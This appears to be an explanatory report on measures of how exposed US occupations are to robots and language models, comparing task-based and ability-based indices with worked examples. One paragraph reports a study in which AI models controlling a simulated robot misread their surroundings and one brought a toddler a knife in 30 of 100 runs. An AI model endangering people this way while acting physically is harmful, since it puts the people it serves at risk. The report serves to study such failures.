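| Task | Reported success | Speed | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place varied warehouse items | Over 99%, according to roboticists | Close to human | In production |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | About 95% in a one-hour uncut video | About 4 times slower | Works in the lab |
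| Fold basic laundry | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | 5 times slower for towels, at least 10 for jeans | Works in the lab |
| Insert a small object, such as a key in a lock | About 52% on average across a set of tasks that included the key | About 5 times slower | Serious limits even in the lab |
| Assemble flat-pack furniture | Only fragments of the task | No full attempt | Early research |

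A warehouse robot with a 95% success rate gets 50 of every 1,000 packages wrong, five times as many as a robot with a 99% success rate. Errors also build up when a job has several steps. If a robot has a 95% chance of completing each of ten steps, and one failure ruins the result, it finishes the job only about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. This is one reason robots can be good at picking things up but bad at tasks with many steps, such as cooking dinner.

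Rivière and Denain consider speed a smaller problem, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. That argument works well for laundry at home, where speed matters little, but less well for paid work. They say that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, so in 20 hours a robot would do what a person does in two to just under seven hours. To match a person's eight-hour shift, a robot could be at most two and a half times slower.

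They regard transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining, as the main bottleneck. In most demonstrations, the robot's makers have trained it for that task in that setting. Physical Intelligence, for example, showed a robot unlocking a door and a lockbox, but it turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those two locks. The company has stronger evidence of transfer in laundry and tidying, where its robots have worked in homes that were not in their training data.

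How much this matters depends on the task's level. A task may still deserve an E1 if a robot can do it only with familiar objects in one prepared room, because the employer can supply the same objects and room every day. It would not deserve an E2 without some evidence that the robot can also handle new objects or settings. The half of physical work rated E1 may therefore include many tasks that robots would fail at under unfamiliar conditions.

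Seven of the 14 tasks had not reached the stage where a robot shows most of the necessary skills with reasonable reliability in a controlled setting, and only four were in commercial use or pilot deployment. These results are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 74%, which looks much more favorable. Rivière and Denain chose their tasks partly for economic relevance and partly because there was enough evidence to judge them, and six of the 14 are household chores. They also excluded scripted machines and set demanding conditions, such as cooking a new recipe after fewer than ten demonstrations. Their findings still support a cautious reading of "can do" in the index, because for many tasks that involve handling objects, a robot's best performance is some way short of what a working day requires.

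### Robots in use in 2026

Warehouses provide the clearest evidence that robots can handle objects reliably enough for paid work. Amazon has more than a million robots, but Rivière and Denain say most have limited autonomy. Vulcan, one of its more capable machines, is a fixed arm that moves items between storage compartments. It adjusts its grip for a book or a bag of sweets, works at close to human speed, and calls a person in the rare cases when it needs help. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right container first.

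These machines support a high rating for packing and moving goods, but perhaps not exactly the rating they seem to support. Vulcan can hardly move from its place and works in a zone that people don't enter. Although it is in a warehouse, its setting is closer to one built for robots than to an orderly human workplace. If much of the evidence for E2 comes from sites like this, the share of work that robots can do without changes to the workplace may be lower than 24%.

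Self-driving taxis are the best-known case of robots working in unstructured places. They carry paying passengers without a driver, but only within certain areas and in some cases with people monitoring them. Driverless trucks are most advanced in remote mines, where thousands of Caterpillar and Komatsu vehicles haul material with little human oversight. Delivery robots are at an earlier stage. Uber Eats has used wheeled ones in parts of Japan for nearly two years, and drones deliver food in a few American cities. Both operate within small zones, and the wheeled robots sometimes get stuck in the middle of the road.

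These services show that a robot can do the task of driving, which is what the index measures. They don't show that a robot could replace a particular driver on a particular route. A taxi driver in a town that no robotaxi company has mapped gets the same score as a taxi driver in a city where those companies already compete for passengers. Drivers may also help people with luggage or wheelchairs, which a self-driving car can't do.

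Humanoid robots get the most attention, but there is the least evidence that they can do useful work. Sartor and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that humanoids had yet to show that they could contribute to meaningful manipulation tasks. One possible exception is at the Chinese battery maker CATL, which says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. Rivière and Denain find this claim notable because the connectors are on flexible cables. Even if CATL is right, its robots repeat one operation in one factory, which is E1 work. Rivière and Denain add that the human shape is rarely the best one for industrial jobs. It has more advantages in homes, where the stairs, cupboards and door handles suit people.

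The hope is that one humanoid could learn many jobs. Companies now usually start with a foundation model, which is trained on large and varied data, and then adapt it to a task. The Toyota Research Institute compared an adapted foundation model with models each trained for a single task, using 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. It found that the adapted model did as well or better on nearly all the tasks. If such models also transfer to new workplaces, they could reduce the time and skill needed to install a robot, which Sartor and colleagues name as major barriers to adoption.

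General-purpose AI models have also started to control robots directly, with mixed results. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, report that OpenAI's Astra has beaten the best specialised robot models at manipulation. They also tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in writing and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing but often misinterpreted their surroundings when controlling the robot, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. These results show that a model that responds well in writing can still fail in control of a robot because it misinterprets its surroundings. They don't show how often such failures would happen in a real home, because the situations were designed to provoke them.

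*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) is a newer test of whether skills transfer to new settings. Language models control a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice attempts at a task and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. A model that had only memorised the practice room would do badly, which makes this a fairer test of general skill than most company videos. It is still a simulation, though, and Rivière and Denain think simulated results carry over to real robots less reliably for handling objects than for moving around.

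### How quickly the levels might change

According to Anthropic, robots have over the long run become able to do about 2% of the remaining physical work each year. E0 tasks now take up 12% of all working time. At that pace, their share would fall by about a quarter of a percentage point in the next year, to about 10% after ten years, and to 6% after about 34 years.

Past progress may be a poor guide to future progress, since most of it came before foundation models, but people have been predicting general-purpose robots too early for decades. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who said in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. Employers plan for more modest growth. InternetUA cites business surveys which suggest that the use of robots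 in the United States could nearly double within three years.

The 2% rate also leaves out a kind of progress that could matter more to workers. Half of physical work is already at E1. If robots became able to do some of it in an ordinary stockroom, that work would move to E2, but the 74% would not change. The clerk's employer, who could never have justified rebuilding the stockroom for a robot, could then use one in the room as it is, if the robot was cheap enough.

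## What changes when jobs are scored by the abilities they need?

Anthropic's ratings will go out of date as robots improve, because each one depends on what robots have already demonstrated. Sartor and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving robots' current performance out of their index, Robotics Occupational Exposure (ROE), published in October 2026. They measured how closely the abilities a job needs relate to what roboticists want machines to do. A job can therefore have a high score even if no robot has done any of its tasks.

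Sartor and colleagues call ROE an upper bound on where robots could affect work. The scores indicate which jobs robots might affect if they could adapt to new tasks, objects and surroundings as flexibly as their makers hope. The scores exclude cost, safety rules and the limits of today's hardware.

### From 78 documents to a score for each ability

Sartor and colleagues began by listing what robots can do. They collected 78 academic, industry and government documents and told Google's Gemini to extract only the categories of robot capability that each document stated explicitly. Gemini then merged the duplicates, which left 16 capabilities in eight domains. Four of the 16 are forms of manipulation: grasping, fine movements within the hand, using tools, and handling soft or unpredictable objects. The rest include moving over ground, planning a route, sensing touch and helping a person with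 a physical task.

In the second step, Sartor and colleagues linked these capabilities to O\*NET's 52 abilities, which makes 16 × 52 = 832 pairs. A small language model, GPT-OSS-20B, rated each pair from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related). They told it to assume that the robot had the capability and to disregard how well present-day robots perform. The model rated every pair five times in each of four roles: robotics engineer, occupational therapist, industrial engineer and workplace safety inspector. Sartor and colleagues averaged the 20 ratings and divided by 4 to give each pair a relatedness between 0 and 1. The relatedness was 1 between fine movements within the hand and finger dexterity, and 0 between flying or swimming and written comprehension.

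An ability's overall relatedness is the sum of its 16 scores:

relatedness of an ability = sum of its relatedness to each of the 16 capabilities

For manual dexterity, the sum works out as follows.

| Domain | Relatedness of each capability | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Human–robot interaction | 0.20, 0.97 | 1.18 |
| Perception and sensing | 0.38, 0.17 | 0.55 |
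| System maintenance and autonomy | 0.26, 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Navigation and spatial awareness | 0.03, 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Locomotion and mobility | 0.12, 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Multi-agent and collective behaviour | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Cognition and planning | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Manual dexterity | | 7.00 |

The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. More than half of the total comes from manipulation, where the model gave all four capabilities the top rating every time. Another 0.97 comes from physical collaboration, presumably because a robot that passes tools to a person or steadies a load also has to use its hands.

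Adding up the scores favours abilities that are relevant to many capabilities. Spatial orientation, which means knowing where you are in relation to your surroundings, has the highest total, at 11.75, and written expression has the lowest, at 0.31. Finger dexterity scores only 4.51, less than the 5.75 for deductive reasoning, because it matters a great deal to a few capabilities and hardly at all to the others. A high total therefore means that an ability is relevant to a lot of what robots do, not that robots are good at it.

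### From abilities to occupations

An occupation's raw score is the average of these totals, weighted as before by each ability's importance and level in the job (importance/5 × level/7). To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the stockroom clerk needs only three abilities.

| Ability | Relatedness | Importance | Level | Weight | Relatedness × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual dexterity | 7.00 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.40 | 2.80 |
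| Oral expression | 1.54 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Written expression | 0.31 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Total | | | | 0.90 | 3.32 |

The clerk's raw score is 3.32 ÷ 0.90, or about 3.7. A packer who needs just as much dexterity but hardly has to speak or write, with weights of 0.10 and 0.05 for those abilities, scores 5.4. ROE divides by the total weight, so it measures the mix of abilities in a job, and an occupation can score high because it demands little besides physical skill.

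The level rating has a stranger effect. If the clerk's work required the highest level of manual dexterity, 7 instead of 3.5, that ability's weight would double and the raw score would rise to 4.7. Yet the job would surely be harder for a robot, since O\*NET's example of a high level of manual dexterity is open-heart surgery. The formula treats a greater need for a robot-related ability as greater exposure. This makes sense if robots will eventually have that ability at every level, but not if they never get beyond the level needed to pack oranges.

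Pile-driver operators are the most exposed, followed by sewing machine operators. Hand sewers, logging equipment operators and people who press clothes complete the top five. Most of the next 15 occupations involve driving or operating machines such as forklifts, lorries, cranes and dredgers, and airline pilots rank 14th. Of the 20 least exposed occupations, 18 are kinds of college teacher, and the other two are telemarketers and door-to-door sales workers.

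Sartor and colleagues also averaged the scores by industry, based on the occupations each industry employs. Of the 250 industries, logging scores highest, followed by truck transportation and coal mining, and legal services score lowest. About 18% of workers are in industries that score more than half a standard deviation above the average, and 46% are in industries more than half a standard deviation below it. The share of workers in highly exposed industries ranges from 7% in the District of Columbia to 31% in Wyoming. These figures describe industries and may be wrong about individuals. For example, a school's bus driver counts as a low-exposure worker because most school employees do other jobs.

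### Which robot capabilities matter to the ranking

With a list of capabilities, researchers can find out which ones the results depend on. Sartor and colleagues removed each capability in turn, recalculated all the scores and recorded how far the average occupation moved in the ranking. They then did the same for whole domains.

| What they removed | Average movement, in percentile points | Share of the most exposed tenth that dropped out |
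|---|---|---|
| Physical collaboration and assistance | 2.5 | 12% |
| Movement over ground | 1.9 | 12% |
| Grasping and handling | 1.5 | 6% |
| Touch and force sensing | 0.4 | 3% |
| All four manipulation capabilities | 11.6 | 36% |
| Both locomotion capabilities | 3.8 | 24% |

Removing any single capability changes occupations' scores little, but removing all four manipulation capabilities changes them much more. For example, removing grasping only lowers the relatedness of manual dexterity from 7.00 to 6.00, because the other three manipulation capabilities are just as closely related to dexterity. Removing all four lowers it to 3.00. When the four are removed separately, the average occupation's score changes by 1.5, 1.2, 1.2 and 0.7 points, which add up to 4.6. Removing them together changes it by 2.5 times that total.

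Manipulation also gets more weight because the list divides it into four capabilities, while cognition and planning has only one. Sartor and colleagues tried averaging the capabilities within each domain before adding up the domains, so that each domain counts equally. The overall order of occupations hardly changes (the rank correlation with the published index is 0.95), but removing locomotion now moves the average occupation by 16.9 points, almost as much as removing manipulation, which moves it by 17.5. Manipulation's large lead over locomotion in the published index therefore comes mostly from how finely the list divides each domain.

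These results also don't show which improvements in robots would affect the most jobs. The formula adds capabilities together, but a robot that packs parts has to see, reach, grasp and feel at the same time. Touch has the smallest effect of the 16 capabilities, but a robot without it might drop half of what it picked up.

Sartor and colleagues suggest building separate indices for different forms of robot. Jacobs's *Collaborative Robots in the Workplace* already contains an index of how feasible it is to bring collaborative robots, or "cobots", into different types of work.

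### Do the scores depend on the language model?

Since a language model supplied all 832 relatedness scores, Sartor and colleagues checked them in several ways. The choice of role made almost no difference to the occupation scores, which had correlations above 0.998 across the four roles. This is weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because all four roles were the same model with different instructions.

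Sartor and colleagues ran a better test by repeating the exercise with another model, Qwen3-14B. The two models' ratings of individual pairs correlated at 0.81, and the resulting occupation scores correlated at 0.98. Part of the disagreement came from how the models used the scale. GPT-OSS-20B rarely gave a 3 and Qwen3-14B rarely gave a 4, so their ratings could differ even when both rated a pair as closely related. Many of the remaining differences cancelled out in the occupation scores, which average over dozens of abilities.

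They also asked seven people to rate 50 of the pairs. The people's average ratings ranked the pairs in much the same order as the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.81, but were higher for 82% of them. Seven raters are too few for firm conclusions, but Lyu and Thompson found the same pattern when language models judged finished work. The models got the order roughly right and the level wrong. Sartor and colleagues accordingly advise readers to treat ROE as a ranking, not an absolute amount of exposure. That advice is hard to reconcile with calling ROE an upper bound, because a ranking doesn't set a level that true exposure cannot exceed.

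### A ranking without any robots in it

The most revealing check uses no information about robots. O\*NET classes 19 of its 52 abilities as physical or psychomotor (involving controlled movement, such as manual dexterity). Sartor and colleagues gave each of these a relatedness of 1 and every other ability a 0, then applied the same formula. An occupation's raw score is then the share of its total ability weight that falls on these 19 abilities. For the clerk this is 0.40 ÷ 0.90, or 44%, and for the packer it is 73%.

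The rank correlation between this simple version and the full ROE is 0.93. Among 774 occupations, that means a typical difference (root mean square) of about 84 places, so the two rankings are not interchangeable for a particular job. But most of the order comes from O\*NET's ratings of how physical each job is, and very little comes from the 78 documents or the language model's 16,640 ratings. Rai argued that AIOE largely measures how cognitive a job is, and ROE has a similar weakness because it largely measures how physical a job is.

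Two language models whose scores for individual pairs agree only moderately can still produce nearly the same ranking of jobs, because almost any scores that separate physical abilities from mental ones will do so. The high correlation between models in the earlier checks therefore shows that the ranking is stable, but it is little evidence that either model's scores accurately reflect what robots do.

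The effect of the list of capabilities is clearest in jobs that score differently on the full and simple indexes. Airline pilots and air traffic controllers score higher on the full index, while dancers and fitness trainers score lower. Spatial orientation and depth perception, which O\*NET does not class as physical, are closely related to what robots do, whereas strength and stamina are not. The higher score makes sense for pilots, who steer a machine through space, as many robots do. It's harder to defend for air traffic controllers, who sit at screens and talk to pilots. If a machine took over their work, it would probably be software rather than a robot. Controllers and delivery robots both need to keep track of where things are, but sharing that ability doesn't mean a robot could do a controller's job.

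The list also made the removal tests possible, and future researchers could combine it with estimates of how mature each capability is. But a researcher who only wants to know which jobs are more exposed than others could largely find out with 19 abilities and a spreadsheet.

### Where the two robot indices disagree

Across all 774 occupations, ROE and the Anthropic index have a rank correlation of 0.78. That is strong agreement for two indices built from different O\*NET data, but an occupation's rank still typically differs by about 148 places between them. When Sartor and colleagues averaged the scores within 22 broad job families, the correlation rose to 0.87. The two indices are therefore a better guide to which kinds of work are exposed than to which particular jobs are.

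Michael Webb's older index, from 2019, scores occupations by how much their O\*NET task descriptions overlap in wording with robot patents. Those patents mostly describe the programmed factory machines of past decades. Across the 332 occupations that Sartor and colleagues could compare, ROE has a rank correlation of 0.79 with Webb's index and 0.77 with Anthropic's. An index of the robots people hope to build therefore ranks jobs much as an index of old factory robots does. The most likely explanation is that all three indices largely separate physical jobs from desk jobs. Comparing the simple 19-ability ranking with Webb's and Anthropic's indices would be one way to test this. If that ranking matched them as well as ROE does, the agreement would have very little to do with robots.

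The disagreements are more informative. ROE gives high scores to dentists, oral surgeons and optometrists, but Anthropic's index puts all three close to zero. A dentist needs steady hands, precise control and good depth perception, which are all closely related to robot capabilities. Dentists need some of these abilities at a high level, which raises their ROE score further. Choi reports that Anthropic's task ratings are low because today's robots can do little of the work that involves direct contact with patients or delicate handwork.

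Bank tellers and casino cashiers who exchange chips for money show the opposite pattern, scoring higher on the Anthropic index than on ROE. Much of a teller's work calls for speaking, listening and arithmetic, which have little to do with robot capabilities. But tellers also handle cash, and machines have counted and dispensed banknotes for decades. Anthropic's definition of a robot is broad enough to include such machines, which probably explains the difference. An ability-based index can't account for cash machines, because they were designed to work without a teller's abilities rather than to copy them.

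Repair work shows the difference on a larger scale. Installation and repair occupations have an average ROE score of 0.92, close to the score for factory production jobs, even though general repairers have low exposure on the Anthropic index. The ROE score is based on abilities, which can be the same in different workplaces. A mechanic who reaches behind a rusted boiler and an assembler who fits the same part on a production line may both need manual dexterity, but only the assembler's employer can arrange the work to suit a robot.

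A job that scores high on ROE and low on the Anthropic index may become exposed to robots later, once they are more capable, or the match between abilities may have been misleading from the start. We can't tell from either index which is true of dentists. The task ratings are clearly more useful to an employer deciding whether to buy a robot soon, because they at least depend on something a robot has done. ROE is better suited to questions about the distant future, as long as the answer doesn't depend on small differences in rank.

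### An earlier ability-based index

Sartor and colleagues describe ROE as the first ability-based measure of exposure to robots. Four years earlier, however, *How to compete with robots by assessing job automation risks and resilient alternatives* (Paolillo, Colella, Nosengo and colleagues, 2022) had matched robots' abilities to those that jobs require. Roboticists at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland, wrote it with economists at the University of Lausanne.

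EPFL's *How to compete with robots* describes how researchers scored jobs by comparing the human abilities each job needs with what robots can do. They took their list of robot abilities from a European Commission planning document for robotics, which groups dozens of them under headings such as manipulation and perception. They then searched research papers, patents and product descriptions to judge how mature each ability was, using the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system that works in practice. They matched these robot abilities to the human ones in O\*NET. A job is at high risk if it depends heavily on abilities that robots have already mastered, such as moving with millimetre precision, and at lower risk if it depends on critical thinking or creativity.

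The result is an automation risk index for 967 jobs. A score of 0 means that robots can replace none of the human skills in a job, and 1 means that they can replace all of them, according to *Will you lose your job to a robot?*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. Physicists have the lowest score, 0.43, and slaughterers and meat packers the highest, 0.78. CORDIS also describes the score as a probability of automation, which would mean that even the safest job has a 43% chance of disappearing. The scores, like ROE, make more sense as a ranking.

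Paolillo and colleagues consider how mature each robot ability is, a question ROE leaves open, but they rate each ability only in general. A factory arm can move with millimetre precision because the part it works on is clamped in a known position, whereas a dentist's patient may flinch. Rating precision as a mature robot ability is therefore fair for the factory arm but greatly overstates what a robot could do in a dentist's surgery. The task ratings handle this better because they specify the kind of setting.

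The Swiss team also used its scores to recommend new careers, which neither 2026 index does. For each job, their method looks for lower-risk alternatives that need little retraining. They simulated thousands of such moves in the US workforce and found that people in the riskiest occupations could reach medium-risk ones with fairly little retraining. For slaughterers and meat packers, CORDIS gives textile machine operator as the most resilient alternative. But ROE ranks sewing machine operators second for exposure and clothes pressers in the top five, so a meat packer who took this advice might well move into one of the most exposed jobs on that index.

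The OECD's *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* is another precedent. It reports a survey of AI experts on how far machines could perform about 100 skills and abilities, and links their answers to occupations through O\*NET. It covers advances in both AI and robotics. Sartor and colleagues cite neither this study nor the Swiss one.

Their claim to be first is therefore too broad. They could reply that both earlier studies combine robots with AI software and estimate the risk of automation, whereas ROE measures only how closely abilities are related. They have a better case for being the first to extend such an index to industries and counties, since the Swiss index ranks only jobs. ROE's main distinction is that it follows AIOE's method closely, with the same 52 abilities and weights. Researchers can therefore compare an occupation's exposure to robots with its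 exposure to language models without also changing how they measure it.

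## Do robots and language models reach different jobs?

ROE and AIOE use the same abilities and weights, so Sartor and colleagues could compare them directly. They took the language-model version of AIOE and the 682 occupations with the same code in both indices, standardised both scores on that sample, and averaged them within 22 job families. The two indices rank the families in nearly opposite order, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

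| Job family | Workers (millions) | Robots (ROE) | Language models (AIOE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 6.3 | +1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transportation and material moving | 9.2 | +1.01 | −0.73 |
| Installation and repair | 6.1 | +0.92 | −0.84 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 7.9 | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| Personal care and service | 2.9 | −0.06 | −0.34 |
| Office and administrative support | 17.4 | −0.69 | +0.69 |
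| Computer and mathematical | 0.2 | −1.11 | +1.45 |
| Legal | 1.3 | −1.43 | +1.39 |

Construction and extraction is the job family most exposed to robots and least exposed to language models. Healthcare practitioners are the only family above average on both indices, and only slightly. Personal care is slightly below average on both. These two families, along with healthcare support, protective services, and arts and media, are within half a standard deviation of the average on both indices. The five employ about 18 million of the 125 million workers in the comparison.

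Individual jobs probably follow the pattern less closely than job families do. When Sartor and colleagues compared ROE with the Anthropic index, averaging within families raised the correlation from 0.78 to 0.87, and it may have strengthened the reversal here too. The healthcare practitioner family, for example, includes oral surgeons, who score high on ROE. The figure for computing is also less reliable than it looks, because the two indices use different editions of the occupational codes. This mismatch removed 92 occupations from the comparison, including those that employ most of the country's computing workers.

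### How much of the reversal comes from the formula

Both indices divide by an occupation's total ability weight, so raising the weight of one ability reduces the share of the others. The stockroom clerk had weights of 0.40 for manual dexterity, 0.30 for oral expression and 0.20 for written expression. Suppose the relatedness of language modelling to these abilities is 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, respectively. The firm then asks the clerk to write better emails, which doubles the weight of written expression to 0.40.

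| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Robot score | 3.32 ÷ 0.90 = 3.7 | 3.38 ÷ 1.10 = 3.1 |
| Language-model score | 0.41 ÷ 0.90 = 0.46 | 0.57 ÷ 1.10 = 0.52 |

The clerk packs as many parts as before, and robots are no worse at packing them, but the job now looks less exposed to robots and more exposed to language models.

With only two kinds of ability the reversal would be complete. Let *p* be the share of a job's weight on physical abilities, and suppose these have a relatedness of 5 to robots and 0.1 to language models, while mental abilities have 1 and 0.8. Then:

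robot score = 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*

language-model score = 0.1*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 − 0.7*p*

The first score rises with *p* and the second falls, so their rank correlation is −1 for any list of jobs with different values of *p*.

The reversal depends on the relatedness scores as well as the formula. If robots and language models were related to the same abilities, the formula would put jobs in the same order on both indices. The scores don't divide neatly between physical and mental abilities. The 19 physical and psychomotor abilities have an average relatedness to robots of 4.9, only a little above the 4.3 for the 21 cognitive ones. Problem sensitivity, the ability to notice that something is wrong or likely to go wrong, scores 7.80, higher than manual dexterity.

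The four language abilities score much lower: 2.07 for oral comprehension, 1.54 for oral expression, 1.06 for written comprehension and 0.31 for written expression. These are presumably the abilities most closely related to language modelling. Desk jobs have higher AIOE scores and lower ROE scores because they need a lot of these abilities. The reversal therefore reflects a real difference between the technologies, but the shared weights make it look stronger than it would if each index had its own data.

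### The same comparison with tasks

Measures built from tasks have a milder version of this constraint, because an hour spent on emails can't also be spent packing. That limit comes from the number of hours in the working day, so writing better emails in the same time would not change how much of the day's work a robot could do.

Sartor and colleagues built such a measure for language models from worker ratings collected by Mertens and colleagues. For each job family, they multiplied the share of tasks on which a model might save at least 10% of the time by the share of answers that workers found acceptable. For legal work, this is 85% × 49.8%, or 42% of tasks. The results range from 12% in construction and extraction to 52% in computer and mathematical jobs, and their rank correlation with AIOE is 0.91.

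Most of that agreement comes from the first number, which varies fivefold between job families, while the acceptance rate varies only from 49.8% to 69.0%. The first number reflects GPT-4's judgement of which tasks a language model could speed up, so it largely separates desk work from physical work. The workers' judgements matter most for legal jobs, which rank second on AIOE but tenth on this measure because workers rejected half of the answers.

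The task-based Anthropic index for robots has a correlation of 0.87 with ROE across job families. If this correlation and the other two (0.91 and −0.93) all covered the same occupations, which they nearly do, the rank correlation between the two task-based measures could be no higher than about −0.25. It is probably much lower. Robots and language models therefore seem to affect different kinds of work, even when the measures don't share ability weights.

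### How the two add up to 80%

Anthropic also estimated how much work the two technologies could affect together. Tasks that robots can do take up 34% of US working time, and tasks exposed to either robots or language models take up about 80%. Language models therefore add:

80% − 34% = 46% of all working time

(Physical tasks coincidentally also take up 46% of working time.) The full figure for language models is higher than 46% if some tasks are exposed to both technologies. Checking parts and writing up the results could be one such task, because a robot might do the checking and a language model the writing.

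The total includes tasks that robots can do only in their most favorable setting, a place built for robots. These tasks account for 23 of the robots' 34 percentage points. Without them, robots cover 11%, and the combined total could be as low as 57% (46% + 11%). It would be higher if language models could help with some of the removed tasks.

The two parts of the total also measure different things. A robot task counts if a robot can do it in some setting. In Anthropic's earlier work on language models, which used the Eloundou ratings, a task counted if a model could at least halve the time it takes a person. Suppose the same test applies here, and that language models exactly halve the time on their 46 points while robots take over all of their 34. People would still work 43% of today's hours, with 23% spent on tasks that models had sped up and 20% on tasks that neither technology affects.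 A reader might expect "80% exposed" to leave only 20%.

### The work that neither can do

Anthropic describes the remaining 20% of working time as highly interpersonal work or work that requires physical skills robots don't have. Physical tasks that robots can't do anywhere, such as dressing a patient's wound, take up 12% of working time. Even if language models could speed up none of these tasks, the tasks would account for only 12 of the 20 percentage points, so at least 8 points must be work that isn't physical.

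Neither robots nor language models can do some of the most important tasks in teaching. According to Anthropic's earlier study, AI can grade homework but can't manage a classroom. Robots can't manage one either. The ability-based indices don't show this. Education and library jobs have the lowest ROE score of any job family, −1.45, and a high AIOE score, +1.02, because teachers do a lot of speaking and writing. Those two scores alone would suggest that teaching is a job for language models.

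The same is true of the stockroom clerk. Robots can do half of the clerk's weekly work and language models another fifth, for a total of 70%. The other 30%, spent serving customers and mending shelves, includes both kinds of remaining work that Anthropic describes.

Manual work and work serving people could shrink for different reasons. Mending a shelf becomes exposed when robots get better at handling objects. Whether serving at the counter is exposed may depend more on what customers want, since a machine can already hold a conversation. Someone buying a bolt might not care whether a machine served them, but the family of a dying patient would probably want to talk to a person.

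### Rating mental and physical demands separately

A single exposure score doesn't show why a machine can't do a task. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, a George Washington University working paper, rate three barriers separately, each from 0 to 4:

| Barrier | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity (C) | What to do is obvious | The worker creates a method that others will follow |
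| Deployment difficulty (D) | The task is purely digital | The worker has to perceive, move and handle things at once, and can't pause for five seconds |
| Regulatory restrictions (R) | No rule limits the use of AI | The task needs a human moral agent |

Each task is rated by what it would take for AI to cut a worker's time on it by at least half, so the same test applies to desk work and physical work. Sorting recycling by hand is rated C1/D3, which means it is mentally simple and physically hard. Drafting a legal brief is rated C3/D0, which means it is mentally hard and physically easy. Abstract reasoning is often easier for machines than seeing and handling things, which people do without effort. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec.

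Using task ratings from three language models, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that 40.2% of US labour time goes to purely digital tasks whose mental demands AI can currently meet and that face no serious professional or legal barriers. Professional standards, laws and the need for moral responsibility keep AI from another 19.6%. The remaining 40.2% needs specialist reasoning, some contact with the physical world, or both. Even in computer and mathematical jobs, 6% of the tasks have mental demands AI can meet but involve something physical.

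The first figure is lower than the 46% that language models add in Anthropic's total, even though it includes any digital tasks that robots could do. One likely reason is that it leaves out work restricted by rules. It also sets a fixed cut-off for mental reach at tasks that call for judgement but not specialist expertise. Models have improved quickly since the paper appeared in March 2026, so that cut-off may already be too low.

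The physical scale doesn't work well for driving. Drivers move through their surroundings without handling particular objects, which suggests D1, but a five-second pause on a motorway could be fatal, which suggests D4. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga count Waymo's driverless taxis as progress at D3. This ambiguity makes the scale a poor guide to what robots will do next, because Rivière and Denain found that robots already navigate commercially but do few industrial or household tasks.

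### A heating repairer's scores

A heating repairer's estimated exposure to robots can depend heavily on the measure. ROE and AIOE suggest that robots will affect repair jobs and language models will not, but the Anthropic index gives general repairers low exposure to robots.

Language models look more useful in repair jobs than the AIOE score suggests. When Mertens and colleagues tested the models, workers accepted more of their answers for repair jobs than for any other job family. However, the tests covered the desk work in these jobs but not the hands-on repairs.

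O\*NET lists "diagnose and repair heating systems" as one task, but also links its tasks to more specific work activities. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga rate each activity separately, so diagnosis gets C2/D0 and repair gets C1/D3. Diagnosis requires judgement but is purely digital, whereas the repair follows a known procedure in a place that may be cramped or unfamiliar. By this measure, a language model could help the repairer now, but a robot could not.

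The D0 for diagnosis is generous. A model can suggest a cause from the pressure readings, the error code and a description of the noise, but somebody first has to go down to the cellar to get them. If that takes most of the time, even a model that reasons perfectly may not halve the total time.

Splitting tasks like this also affects at most 27% of them. It turns 18,796 tasks into 23,850 task-activity pairs, and each split task accounts for at least one of the 5,054 additional pairs. Many of the unsplit tasks may still combine mental and physical work.

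A nurse's job is also mixed, since a language model could draft case notes but no robot can yet dress a wound. The near-zero scores for healthcare practitioners on ROE and AIOE could describe two situations that nurses would experience very differently. Each technology might do a little of every task, or a language model might do most of the paperwork while no machine does any of the bedside work.

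### When both technologies affect the same job

A job that both robots and language models speed up can change more than their separate effects suggest. Suppose a heating repair takes one hour of diagnosis and two hours of hands-on work, and the repairer has 30 hours a week for repairs.

| What takes half as long | Hours per repair | Repairs per week | Extra repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 10 | 0 |
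| Diagnosis | 2.5 | 12 | 2 |
| Hands-on work | 2 | 15 | 5 |
| Both | 1.5 | 20 | 10 |

One improvement alone adds two repairs a week and the other alone adds five, but together they add ten, not seven. This is because the hours saved on each repair add up, and each hour saved raises output per worker more when the repair already takes less time.

The gain is smaller if the job includes work that neither technology speeds up. If the repairer also drives for an hour to each customer, a repair takes four hours at first and two and a half with both improvements. Output then rises by 60%, compared with 100% without the drive. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga draw on the economists Jones and Tonetti for the general idea that the slowest-improving part of a process, the "weak link", governs how fast the whole improves.

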